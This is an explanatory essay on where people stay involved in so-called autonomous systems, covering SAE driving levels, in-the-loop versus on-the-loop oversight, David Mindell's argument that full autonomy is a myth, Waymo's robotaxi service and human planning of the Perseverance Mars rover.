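# Where people remain in autonomous systems, and how their roles shape the results

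## What "autonomous" means and how to find the people involved

A driverless taxi stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. It sends a question and its camera pictures to a person in a remote office. The person sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go on, which it does.

In ordinary speech, an autonomous machine does its work without anybody operating it. People use the word for robotaxis like this one, delivery robots, drones, driverless metros, warehouse robots and planetary rovers. Lately they also use it for software agents, which are AI models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human input between steps. All of these systems depend on people. Someone chose the streets that the taxi may use. Someone answered its query about the bag, someone will clean its seats tonight, and if a police officer wants the car moved,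 someone will have to take the call. Where these people are and when they do their part affect how well the system works, how safe it is, and who bears the consequences when something goes wrong.

The bag is a stock example from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering profession's standard vocabulary for driving automation. The taxonomy uses it to illustrate remote assistance, in which a distant person gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps control of its own movement. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes.

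### Automation and autonomy

Automation is a simpler idea than autonomy. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A lift without an attendant is one example. The definition does not specify how long the machine can run unattended.

Autonomy is harder to define. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) distinguishes it from automation by the technology inside the machine. Automation follows fixed rules to perform predefined tasks with predictable results, while autonomy belongs to AI-driven systems that perform tasks without human intervention in specific operating contexts. Specifying the operating context is useful, but the technology inside the machine is a less useful guide to where people are involved. A driverless airport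 shuttle on an enclosed track can follow fairly simple rules and run all day with nobody at the controls, and SAE International notes that such shuttles have existed for decades. A car that relies heavily on machine learning might need a person's help every few miles, which would make it less independent than the shuttle even though it has more AI.

SAE International would rather drop the word "autonomous". Robotics researchers first used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Popular usage then broadened it to cover anything automated, which makes it unclear whether a vehicle depends on communication or cooperation with someone outside it. SAE calls a vehicle that depends on outsiders for important functions "cooperative rather than autonomous", and the taxi with the bag would presumably count as cooperative. The word also conflicts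 with its legal meaning of self-government, since even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands.

These objections are fair, but people will keep using the word, and an all-or-nothing definition would group a taxi that drives for hours between questions to a person with a car that somebody steers by radio. The historian of technology David Mindell goes further in stressing the dependence on people and calls full autonomy a myth. A relative definition can be checked against facts. An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a stated task, in stated conditions, for a stated time, without human input during that time.

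### Task, conditions and time

A claim of autonomy means very little until someone fills in all three blanks. One of them is the system's operating conditions, which are the places, weather, speeds and situations in which its designers mean it to work unaided. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that collects parts at a seaport and takes them along prescribed roads to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day. The same truck, unchanged, would not count as autonomous at midnight. Another example is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

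Even when the task and the place stay the same, a system may be able to work without help for only a short time. SAE International describes a highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature continues by using its other sensors and a digital map and by following the vehicle in front. If the lines fade again and stay faded, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

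A machine can be autonomous in one task and not in another. A single car may have cruise control that manages only its speed, a highway feature that also steers while the driver watches the road, a traffic-jam feature that does all the driving but needs a person ready to step in, and a valet feature that parks the car with nobody inside. The car is autonomous when it uses the valet feature but not when it uses the highway feature.

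Whether a system counts as autonomous also depends on how broadly the task is defined. Driving a passenger to the station is a narrow task, while running a taxi service also involves dealing with dirty seats and lost phones and choosing which districts to serve. A company can truthfully claim autonomy for the narrow task while employing many people on the broad one. SAE International defines the driving task narrowly, including steering, speed, watching the road and planning manoeuvres but excluding trip scheduling and the choice of destination. Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) take a view closer to the broad one in *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*. Drawing on 50 interviews, they look behind the story in which an infallible artificial driver replaces an error-prone human one, and ask what such vehicles are likely to stay attached to.

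### Four roles

The people involved in an autonomous system do four kinds of work: direction, decision, maintenance and communication. One employee may do all four in an afternoon, so these categories don't correspond to job titles.

Direction means setting the goal and limits, and preparing what the machine needs, before it starts its task. A dispatcher who puts twenty taxis into service in the city centre is directing them, and so is the mapper who recorded its streets. When a remote assistant draws a new path around roadworks, the work counts as decision, despite its resemblance to direction, because the assistant is dealing with one situation in the middle of a trip. SAE International draws much the same boundary. Remote assistance may include giving a vehicle revised goals, but choosing its destination or when a trip begins is dispatching, even when the same person does both.

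A person in the decision role settles a question that comes up while the machine is working, as the person who recognised the empty bag did. Remote driving also counts, because it is a rapid series of such decisions. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a certain stop sign is not in the decision role. The announcement changes what the taxi ought to do, but it is part of the road, much like a traffic light, and the machine still has to interpret it. SAE International likewise does not count such an officer, or a motorist who flashes headlamps to invite overtaking, as a remote driver.

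Maintenance keeps a machine fit for work or makes it fit again. It includes cleaning, charging, repair and correcting software faults. It doesn't include everything people do after a breakdown. For example, a delivery vehicle on a closed campus might break down, park itself at the roadside and return to its yard under the control of a remote driver. The driver is deciding how the vehicle moves rather than repairing it, so maintenance begins only when the mechanic at the yard starts work.

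Communication here means speaking for the machine to other people, such as passengers, police or neighbours. For example, an employee might tell a fire crew over the phone what a stopped taxi will do next. The remote assistant's instruction to the taxi does not count, because it goes only to the machine.

### In the loop and on the loop

We can know what someone does for a machine without knowing whether it could have gone ahead without them. Engineers and lawyers usually describe this difference with the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop", which they use loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that "human in the loop" can describe both a worker whom a learning system repeatedly queries for labels and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The worker is indispensable to the result, while the manager usually makes no difference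 to it.

To address this, Baum and Laux define the terms by a person's causal role instead of their position. A person is in the loop of a decision process if no run of the process can produce a decision that takes effect without that person's contribution. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process steps in. A person is on the loop if every default run produces a decision, but in some possible run the person steps in and prevents, changes or overrides the decision, or the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

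The distinction exposes a weakness in the best-known scale of automation, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. A designer can apply the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, then acts if there is no veto. These levels are only one small step apart on the scale.

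If the human is away, though, a level 5 system does nothing until she returns, while a level 6 system goes ahead. Baum and Laux hold that the two levels differ in kind because her silence counts as a no at level 5 and as a yes at level 6. When a remote operator's connection drops, a machine that needs approval gets stuck, and a machine subject to a veto does something that nobody has reviewed. Which is worse depends on the job. A stuck taxi blocks a street, but one that wrongly goes ahead may hit someone.

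Two cases could blur the line between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. The first is an on-the-loop person who steps in. That person is necessary for that particular outcome, whereas a person in the loop is necessary for every outcome. The second is a person who watches and chooses not to intervene. If the rules require a sign-off, that person is in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become. If they don't, the decision would have been the same with nobody watching, although the person could have stopped a bad one. Whether either arrangement amounts to the oversight the law requires is a separate question.

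Baum and Laux illustrate the distinction with a vehicle. It will not change lanes until a person confirms, so for lane changes that person is in the loop. It chooses its own route around traffic, and the person can but need not override it, so for routing the same person is on the loop. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but someone may be able to adjust beforehand how sensitive the braking is or at what distance it triggers, perhaps within a range set by law. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control and count it as a form of being on the loop, because the person shapes in advance what the vehicle may do.

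Anticipatory control and design both constrain what a machine does later. Baum and Laux distinguish them by three conditions, all of which anticipatory control must meet: the person acts on a system already in service, has a particular deployment in mind, and can observe how the system behaves and revise the setting. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is design. In terms of the four roles, anticipatory control is direction that stays open to revision.

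Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on which process one has in mind, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. In the example of the taxi and the bag, if the process is deciding whether to drive over the object, the taxi cannot do it alone, so the remote assistant is in the loop. If the process is deciding what to do next, the taxi had already decided by itself to stay put, and the assistant then changed that decision, so the assistant is on the loop. Both descriptions are correct, but a company that wants its staff to seem unnecessary has a reason to prefer the second, so it is worth checking which process a claim refers to.

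### What the driving levels leave out

The familiar scale for road vehicles is SAE International's. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person because it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop, such as by parking at the kerb, when it cannot continue. It drives only within limited operating conditions. Level 5 removes those limits and covers any road that a typically skilled human driver could manage.

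The document defines roles for people outside the vehicle, including dispatchers and remote assistants. It also lists the work of running a driverless fleet, such as checking that vehicles are ready, authorising trips, handling emergencies, dealing with the police and doing repairs. Hardly any of this work affects the level of automation. A remote person changes the level only by taking over the driving. A feature that sometimes relies on a remote person to take over is Level 3, while one that relies on a remote person only for advice can be Level 4, however often it needs the advice.

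The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intends the feature to do, and SAE International says that no practical test could verify it conclusively. A prototype meant for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even while a test driver sits in it and intervenes. The document warns that the levels describe roles and do not rank vehicles by merit or sophistication, so people who read a high number as a sign that few humans are involved are mostly at fault for the mistake.

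The ten-level scale has a different gap. It describes one human and one computer sharing a decision, so it leaves out an operator who divides her attention among thirty machines, as well as mechanics and mappers.

### The removal test

A more direct way to find the people is to imagine removing one group of them and consider how long the system would still do its task acceptably. This removal test is introduced here and is not established in the literature, but it closely resembles a robotics measure called neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without its operator's attention before its performance drops below a set threshold. The removal test extends this idea from operators to anyone whose work the system uses, including people who never see the machine move.

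Whoever runs the test first has to decide what "acceptably" means, because a taxi service that tolerates a few stranded cars will last longer than one that tolerates none. They also have to recognize that the test removes a group's future work but leaves its past work in place. If the mappers are dismissed, for example, the service still has the maps they already made.

We can apply this to a robotaxi fleet by removing one group of people at a time while the others keep working. The durations below are rough estimates based on what each group does, and those for a real fleet could differ a good deal.

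Without the remote staff, each car keeps running until it meets something it cannot manage, makes a safe stop and stays there. How fast the service decays depends on the intervention rate, which is how often people have to step in. Suppose, for illustration, that each car needs help on average once in every 10 hours of driving, at random moments. The share of cars still running after *t* hours is then e^(−*t*/10), so a tenth of the fleet is stranded after a little over an hour, and half of it after about seven. If each car needs help only once in 100 hours, it takes about ten and a half hours to strand the first tenth. The formula is optimistic in one respect, because it ignores that a stopped taxi can get in the way of other taxis. If the remote staff also answer calls from passengers and police, those calls go unanswered too, and a fire crew blocked by a stopped taxi has nobody to call.

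If the person who is supposed to be ready to take over a Level 3 car is absent, the system keeps driving normally until it next requests a takeover. SAE International expects it to continue driving for at least several seconds after the request. Some vehicles will then stop in their lane as a last resort, but SAE's standard does not require this.

Without cleaners, most cars would get through the day. But a car in which a passenger has been sick would be out of service at once, however well it drives, because carrying passengers acceptably is part of the task. If the cleaners also wipe the cameras and other sensors, bad weather could cause problems as early as the first muddy afternoon. Otherwise, the service would probably become unpleasant over a few days.

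The mappers' absence takes longer to show, perhaps weeks, depending on how often the streets change. A taxi that meets roadworks missing from its map may stop and call for remote assistance, and a remote assistant gives it a path around them. Passengers notice a short delay, while the remote staff get busier because they now do work during trips that the mappers used to do beforehand. Removing one group at a time can therefore make each look less important than it is, since another group covers for it. If the mappers and the remote staff were both removed, the service would fail sooner than if only one group were.

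If the engineers left, months might pass before anyone outside the company could tell, because the software would keep working as before. But the company could no longer correct newly discovered faults or adapt the software to new traffic rules. Such a fault would probably affect every car running the same software, so the group with the longest removal time may also be the one whose absence does the most damage at once. A long removal time shows that a group does its work well before the effects appear, but it doesn't measure how much the work matters.

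Removing people to test whether a system needs them is least reliable for people on the loop. The absence of someone in the loop is noticeable the next time the process needs them. But if a supervisor steps in only once a year, the system may run perfectly for eleven months without them, which looks like proof that they weren't needed. The test has to last long enough to include the kind of event the supervisor was there to catch.

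## The argument that full autonomy is a myth

Every group in the removal test eventually mattered to the taxi fleet. David Mindell, an engineer and historian who had worked on undersea robots for some 25 years by 2015, thinks the same is true of every machine that people call autonomous. He therefore argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves*, published that year, that robotics is not heading towards full autonomy and that engineers who aim for it are pursuing the wrong goal.

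### Mindell's three myths

The myth of linear progress is the belief that technology moves from direct human involvement to remote control and then to fully autonomous robots. When Mindell joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in 1988, he and his colleagues shared this belief and expected crewed submarines to give way to remotely operated vehicles, and those to autonomous ones. Instead, the three kinds of vehicle grew more alike, as he described in an October 2015 talk at Google (transcript on VoiceTube). Engineers gave autonomous vehicles acoustic links to stay in touch with the ship, newer vehicles could switch between remote control and running alone, and the crewed submarine *Alvin* got software first designed for autonomous vehicles.

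The myth of replacement is the idea that machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell holds that automation tends to make a task more complex rather than just mechanising it, and that it often adds to the workload or shifts it around.

The myth of full autonomy is that robots can operate entirely on their own, now or in the future. Mindell accepts that machines act alone for certain periods, but he says any apparently autonomous system has a "wrapper of human control" that makes it useful. For example, an undersea vehicle might survey the seabed unaided for a day or two, but people on a ship decide where it goes, and it returns to them to recharge and deliver its data.

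He therefore asks where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when they are doing it. He finds these questions more useful than asking whether a machine is manned or unmanned, and the removal test is one way to answer them.

Instead of full autonomy, Mindell recommends what he calls situated autonomy, meaning machines that work well among people in places such as factories and cities. In Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017), he says that machines have become much better at moving through physical environments but have only begun to learn to move through human ones. By his account, getting an aircraft to take off, fly and land by itself was a solved problem in the 1990s, but doing so at a busy airport, in airspace full of other aircraft, was not.

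He had run into this problem while working on a cargo helicopter for the US Navy's research office. The helicopter was supposed to find its own landing place and bring supplies to marines in remote areas. When his team described the plan, marines who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan were horrified at the thought of a ten-ton aircraft bearing down on them at 100 knots. So the team gave the person on the ground, who was not a pilot and had 15 minutes of training, a few simple commands, such as to circle, choose another landing zone or go away. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the project under the headline "Navy Drones With a Mind of Their Own".

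Mindell's ideal is a system that its user can make more or less automatic as the situation requires. He calls it the "perfect five", after the middle of the ten-level scale of automation, although a level 5 computer on that scale acts only if a human approves.

### What Bradshaw and colleagues add

Two years before Mindell's book, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) attacked many of the same beliefs in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. Three of their seven myths are about autonomy itself: that it is a single quantity, that its levels can guide a research programme, and that it is a component an engineer can add to a machine. Their criticism of levels is hard to reconcile with Mindell's perfect five, but their objection to treating autonomy as a single quantity supports his argument.

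They split autonomy into self-sufficiency, which is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, which is its freedom from outside control. A machine can have more of one than the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA let them do. Because a failure would have cost so much, a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. A machine with a lot of freedom and little ability has the opposite problem. If the rovers are typical, making a machine more capable won't by itself remove the people controlling it, since they may be there because of the stakes.

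Bradshaw and colleagues also call it a myth that autonomous systems are autonomous. They argue that no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. Even a home thermostat seems autonomous if its task is narrow enough, but it would not do well outdoors in Antarctica.

Bradshaw and colleagues also reject the idea that machines simply replace people or multiply what people can do. When a household robot takes over a chore, its owner has to set its goals, watch its progress and correct it, which takes different skills from doing the chore. The total amount of work does not necessarily fall either. They cite the "law of stretched systems", which holds that people use any improvement to work faster and more intensely, until the system is again at its limit.

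The last two myths are that full autonomy makes collaboration with people unnecessary, and that it is both possible and always desirable. Bradshaw and colleagues consider full autonomy "barely possible", but they accept that there is a good case for minimising human involvement in some industrial manufacturing jobs.

### The argument in steps

Neither work sets out its reasoning as a formal argument, but together they support something like this:

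1. Every machine in real use has depended on people.
2. Automation has moved those people and changed their work, but it has not removed them.
3. Nothing now in view will end this pattern.
4. So full autonomy is not where development leads.

The first premise is true, but perhaps only because any dependence on other people counts against full autonomy. A surgeon depends on an anaesthetist, on nurses and on the people who taught her, and a pilot depends on mechanics and air traffic controllers. By this standard neither is autonomous. Mindell and Bradshaw et al. both quote the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, as saying in a 2012 report that machines are no more fully autonomous than soldiers or sailors are. They offer the comparison as support for the premise, but if soldiers lack full autonomy too, a machine's lack of it doesn't show whether the machine could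 do a soldier's job.

Mindell sets the standard even higher in the VoiceTube talk. He used to say that only a rock is truly autonomous, until his geologist friends reminded him that the environment shapes rocks too. If nothing meets the standard, it's hard to believe any engineer was trying to meet it. The people at Google who wanted a driverless car still expected passengers to tell it where to go.

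The premise would be more informative if it were limited to people who contribute while the machine is working, but it would then be false, because lifts and thermostats run without that help.

But even the weak version can be useful, because it helps us notice people we might otherwise overlook. Mindell examined the configuration file of a car from the DARPA Grand Challenge, a US military contest for driverless vehicles, and found 1,300 parameters that people had set by hand. In an interview for the podcast Soonish (2025), he gave the example of setting whether another car is too close at 1.2 metres or at 0.9. Whoever chooses that number affects every later encounter, even though they aren't there.

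### Evidence from hard places

Most of the historical evidence bears on the second premise. One of Mindell's best cases is *Jason*, a robot that explored the seabed at the end of a cable. *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell, 2015) describes its control room on the ship, where a pilot, an engineer, a navigator and a data logger worked. A chief scientist usually sat behind the pilot, and the room had space for ten or twenty others. The crewed submersible *Alvin* held three people. Taking people out of the vehicle therefore increased the number who could take part in a dive.

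The US Air Force's Predator drones were meant to fly without human assistance, but according to Robohub they ended up needing hundreds of people to operate them. Mindell recalls that the engineers on the Apollo computer imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the moon and one to go home. But Neil Armstrong took over from the automatic targeting and landed in a semi-automatic mode. The space shuttle had an automatic landing system, but no crew ever used it to land. Instead, the commander flew by joystick, following guidance from the same system.

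Submersibles, spacecraft and military drones, however, are expensive and rare, and their failures can kill people or ruin a mission, so it makes sense to pay a large team to look after each one. In the VoiceTube talk, Mindell quotes James Kinsey, an engineer at Woods Hole, who noticed that owners want to keep track of expensive machines. A taxi company with thousands of similar cars has good reason to spend less on people per car.

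The tasks differ too. Kinsey had planned to let his vehicles trace plumes of hot water back to vents in the seabed by themselves. He came to think this was a mistake, because in exploration the task is poorly defined and the surroundings keep changing. When a vehicle suddenly wandered off to the southwest, the people watching could not tell whether it was following its plan or malfunctioning. A taxi ride, by contrast, has a known destination, and the company can study thousands of earlier rides along the same streets.

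Mindell deliberately chose extreme environments because people there have had to rely on robots for 30 or 40 years. This gives him a long record, but his examples aren't representative. The selection partly works against his argument, because Mindell thinks other people are what makes autonomy difficult, and there are no pedestrians on the seabed. But systems chosen for their difficulty will naturally involve many human experts. The selection also leaves out lifts, which have long run without attendants but still need mechanics.

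The lift also shows that people can move to other roles and become fewer at the same time. If a company replaced a thousand drivers with a hundred remote assistants, cleaners and mappers, Mindell would be right that the machines had not taken over the jobs one for one, but 900 jobs would still be gone. Bradshaw and colleagues say only that more autonomy does not *always* require fewer people. Mindell is blunter in Soonish, saying that new technologies displace people and that doing more work with less labour is almost the definition of technology. The second premise is therefore well supported if it means that automation changes the remaining work and leaves some of it to people, but it gives no reason to expect the amount of work left to people to stay the same.

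### From the record to the future

The third premise extends this pattern into the future, and Mindell acknowledges that he is generalising from cases. "I'm not arguing this from first principles," he says in MIT News' *Robots and us*, citing 40 years of examples. When someone at Google asked whether the perfect five would still apply in 20 years, he said he thought so but could be wrong. Two years later he said that the history of technology "does not predict the future", though it reveals patterns that might recur.

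How far to trust this pattern depends on why people kept returning to the machines. In an October 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, Mindell argued that full autonomy assumes engineers have completely understood the task and its surroundings before the trip begins. In practice, people on the spot notice things that nobody foresaw. This is a good reason to involve them, but it should weaken as a machine repeats a task and its engineers learn from the surprises. The caution that held back the Mars rovers may also fade as a safety record builds up.

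Technical progress can also favor keeping people involved. Mindell says that better communications made fully automated submersibles less attractive, because even a little contact with people made the vehicles more effective. So we can't tell whether people will stay involved just from knowing that machines will improve.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't quite follow. Suppose a car needs help once in ten hours of driving this year, once in a hundred hours a few years from now, and once in a thousand some years later. The car depends on people at every stage, yet it is plainly moving towards full autonomy, even if it never gets there. To rule this out, Mindell would have to show that the dependence stops shrinking. The perfect five is in effect a claim that it does, and he made that claim easier to check by applying it to cars.

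### The 2015 forecast and the robotaxis

In *Robots and us*, Mindell predicted that the fully driverless car would not be the most successful kind. He argued that Google's car would have to identify every nearby object correctly, rely on perfectly updated maps and avoid all software glitches, and that people would be uncomfortable handing over something as fundamental as driving to "a big, opaque corporation". He told IEEE Spectrum that he expected fully autonomous vehicles in niches with well-controlled conditions, such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases.

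Google's project became Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that its driverless service was open in 14 cities by September 2026. Using data from the state regulator, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day. Mindell was wrong on both points, since city streets are not a well-controlled niche and many people are evidently willing to let a big corporation drive them.

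It is less clear whether driverless cars are the "most successful" kind. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) gives Waymo's total as 200 million driverless miles after more than 15 years of work. *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy* (Leonard, Mindell and Stayton, 2020) reports that Tesla drivers had already covered over 3 billion miles with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla's total in 2020 was therefore about 15 times Waymo's in 2026. But this partly reflects how many ordinary cars Tesla has sold, and it doesn't show that supervised driving works better.

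The financial evidence is mixed. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though the division also includes other businesses. Hubbard adds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. One can still argue that driver assistance is the more successful product. Mindell's forecast may still be correct as he worded it, but his reasons for it have held up poorly.

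His later predictions were more cautious and have held up better. Leonard and colleagues expected fully automated driving to stay within limited regions and climates for at least a decade, to spread region by region, and to create jobs in remote management. Waymo has expanded one city at a time. The researchers also expected automated driving to reach places with cold winters even later. The opening in Denver counts against that prediction, although the public service there has not yet run through a winter.

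In the Soonish interview, recorded in May 2025, Mindell called the driverless car an "Odyssey", 15 years into its development, and took it as a sign that progress is slower "when it comes to stuff that can kill you". He also said that unmanned airliners were a long way off but not impossible. These remarks are about the pace of progress, whereas in 2015 he had argued that full autonomy was the wrong goal. It would be unfair to read them as a retraction, because the interviewer had asked him about pace.

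Mindell could reply that Waymo's success supports him, because its service looks rather like situated autonomy. In 2011, Sebastian Thrun of Google wrote that the company's prototypes could "drive anywhere a car can legally drive". The fleet that came to market serves chosen cities and has people on call, whom Waymo has likened to a "phone-a-friend", according to a press report in testimony to the Oregon Legislature. Leonard and colleagues point out that autonomy traditionally meant independence from infrastructure, while cars of this kind typically need detailed maps, clearly painted lines and some remote monitoring. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that deploying such cars safely at scale takes more than better AI.

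It's a good reply to Thrun, but it doesn't show that Mindell's forecast was right. In 2015, Mindell wanted car automation to keep "the human deeply involved in the experience", and he meant the person in the car. A Waymo passenger has no part in the driving. If a remote helper is enough to prove him right, the forecast could hardly have failed, since any taxi company will employ someone to answer when a car gets stuck.

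Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, takes the opposite view in The Michigan Engineer (2025). He says that either you need a human driver behind the wheel or you don't, and "everything else is nuance". This is a fair description of the driving task, but the taxi service as a whole also relies on people to map the streets, answer queries from the cars and clean the seats.

### What is left of the claim

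The claim that full autonomy is a myth might mean only that every machine depends on human purposes and labour. That is true, but it is equally true of a lift, and it doesn't help anyone decide how to build or regulate a machine.

The claim might instead mean that no machine can do a worthwhile task without human help during the task. Working systems contradict this for particular tasks. Lifts run all day without such help, driverless metros run with nobody driving them, and robotaxis complete some trips without calling for help. Mindell sometimes seems to mean this stronger claim, especially when writing about cars, but the historical cases don't support it.

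A more modest claim, between the two, is that where and when people take part changes how well a system works, how safe it is, and who bears the costs. Unlike the trivial claim, this one could turn out to be false. For example, it might have made no difference to a dive whether the scientists were on the seabed in *Alvin* or on the ship with *Jason*. Mindell says it made a great deal of difference, because the people in *Jason*'s control room could discuss in a large group what they were seeing, and he remembers a stronger sense of being on the seabed than the submarine ever gave. But he was a member of the team, and he offers no measure of whether the science was better. Better evidence would come from comparing the errors, delays, injuries and costs of similar systems that place people differently or call on them at different moments.

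## Direction: the people who set the goal and prepare the ground

The people who direct an autonomous system often finish their work before it starts moving. They choose its goal and limits, and may also plan its route, map the place where it will work, or produce the examples its software learns from. They are easy to overlook because they may be off duty or in another job when the effects of their work appear.

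Not every choice made in advance is direction. By Baum and Laux's test, one that nobody can revisit during the system's life is design.

Engineers cannot replace the wheels on Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in February 2021, but they can change its software from Earth, including the setting for the steepest ground it may cross by itself. At landing, the limit was a cautious 16 degrees. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was enough for nearly all the driving on the crater floor in the first three years. Then the rover reached steeper and rockier ground, and from 20 March to 24 May 2024 it could not use autonomous navigation at all. People had to choose its path during those two months, partly because of a limit someone had set years earlier. Engineers formed a group to revise the limits, ran simulations to check that a higher tilt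 was acceptable, and rewrote parts of the driving software.

### Why a Mars rover drives itself

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to arrive. In December 2025 the distance was 362 million kilometres and the delay about 20 minutes. A rover that sent a query to Earth then would have waited at least 40 minutes for the answer. Perseverance averages about 93 metres an hour under autonomous navigation, so it could have driven roughly 60 metres during each wait.

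In practice the wait is longer, because people plan in daily cycles. First comes the downlink, in which the rover sends its pictures and a report on its own condition. Scientists and engineers then decide what it should do next, and engineers turn the decision into commands and check them. The uplink carries the commands to Mars through NASA's network of large radio antennas, and the rover carries them out alone. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) compares the rover to a lone driver in a desert who gets no more than one phone call a day. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which built the rover and runs it for NASA.)

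This schedule means the rover has to drive autonomously. Pictures from orbit miss many rocks, and a rover that stopped for instructions at each one would make little progress. The choice of what to study can wait for the scientists, because an interesting rock will still be there tomorrow. Waiting loses a day but gives them time to consider the choice. This difference between driving and choosing what to study shrinks as drives get longer, because a rover that travels beyond the view in yesterday's pictures passes rocks that no scientist has seen up close. The scientists can't name those rocks in advance, but they could tell the rover what kinds to look for, which would still be direction.

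A wildfire near JPL in January 2025 created something close to a test of what happens when a rover loses the people who direct it. The laboratory closed to everyone except emergency personnel, and according to Maimone and colleagues the project suspended Perseverance's operations for twelve days. The rover can manage a weekend by itself, and NASA describes a plan covering three Martian days in which it drove 509.75 metres without intervention from the ground. But it needs people to give it a new plan when the old one runs out.

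### How the planners agree

The people planning a rover's day want different things from it, but it can be in only one place at a time. Ramaswamy, Kim and Davidoff (2021) describe hundreds of operators from different disciplines who must agree on a plan within a fixed period, often revising it as they learn about one another's constraints.

The best accounts of these meetings come from an earlier mission, which landed the rovers Spirit and Opportunity in 2004. The computer scientist William Clancey observed the science teams that year and later interviewed six scientists. Clancey (2009) writes in *Mars Exploration Rover (MER)* that the day began with short talks on the latest results. Groups of scientists organised by theme then told a working group what they wanted the rover to do. By the end of the day they had to agree on one sequence of actions, which engineers turned into code. Anyone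 who wanted a special observation had to give a scientific reason for it, ideally a hypothesis to test.

The geologists generally wanted to drive on, while the chemists wanted to stay and measure. One geologist complained that the chemists wanted "to stop at every god-damn rock!" When Spirit set out for hills it might not last long enough to reach, the team compromised by repeating a set of key observations every fourth day. The engineers were mostly concerned with keeping the rover working. In a long argument over which way to drive around a rock formation called Home Plate, one geologist pressed for counter-clockwise. The team chose clockwise, mainly because winter was coming and the solar-powered rover might get stuck in shadow.

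The sociologist Janet Vertesi spent more than two years with the same mission, and her paper *Seeing like a Rover* examines how its members decided where to move the robots. *Seeing Like A Rover*, The Space Review's review of her later book, describes a rule of asking everyone at the end of the planning meeting whether they are "happy" with the plan. An American Institute of Physics interview with Vertesi contrasts the Mars team's consensus approach with that of a team exploring Saturn, which put more weight on fitting together the separate goals of its sub-teams.

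Planners also have to predict what a machine they can't see will be able to do. Vertesi watched them act out its movements with their arms and feet. One scientist in Clancey's book on the mission said they had started with engineering diagrams of the rover's reach but gradually needed them less and then not at all, as they developed a sense of its body. In *Life among the MERtians*, a review of the book, Pyne thinks Clancey makes too much of the idea of "inhabiting" the rover in order to put people on Mars. That is a fair criticism of the claim that the scientists were exploring in person, but the skill seems real. It also takes practice, which matters if software is going to do more of the planning.

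### How much of the driving is autonomous

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that the rover had driven 45.22 kilometres, more than 90% of it using AutoNav, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity.

Maimone and colleagues also give the 90% figure, for driving up to December 2025, but their breakdown by driving mode shows that the rover covered only 75.28% of its distance in the mode in which it steers around obstacles by itself. It covered another 23.42% in a mode in which it follows the path sent from Earth and ignores any terrain analysis its computer may be doing. They don't explain the difference. Perhaps the higher figure includes drives on which the rover analysed the ground but didn't use the results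 to steer. About three quarters is the safer figure for the share of driving in which the rover chose its own way around obstacles, and it is still a huge change from 5%.

Even on those drives, people limit where the rover can go. AutoNav recognises large rocks and steep slopes but, as NASA notes, doesn't detect sand, so the planners mark sandy areas on its map as keep-out zones. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) explains that the software looks up to 15 metres ahead and evaluates possible routes based on the terrain under each wheel and the zones people have marked.

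An autonomous drive can take a lot of preparation. On 19 June 2025 Perseverance set the record for a single day's drive, covering 411.7 metres, all but about eight of them autonomously. The team had arranged for it to start as soon as its motors were warm, and allowed for the tilt of the ground so that it could drive late into the day without the Sun shining into its cameras.

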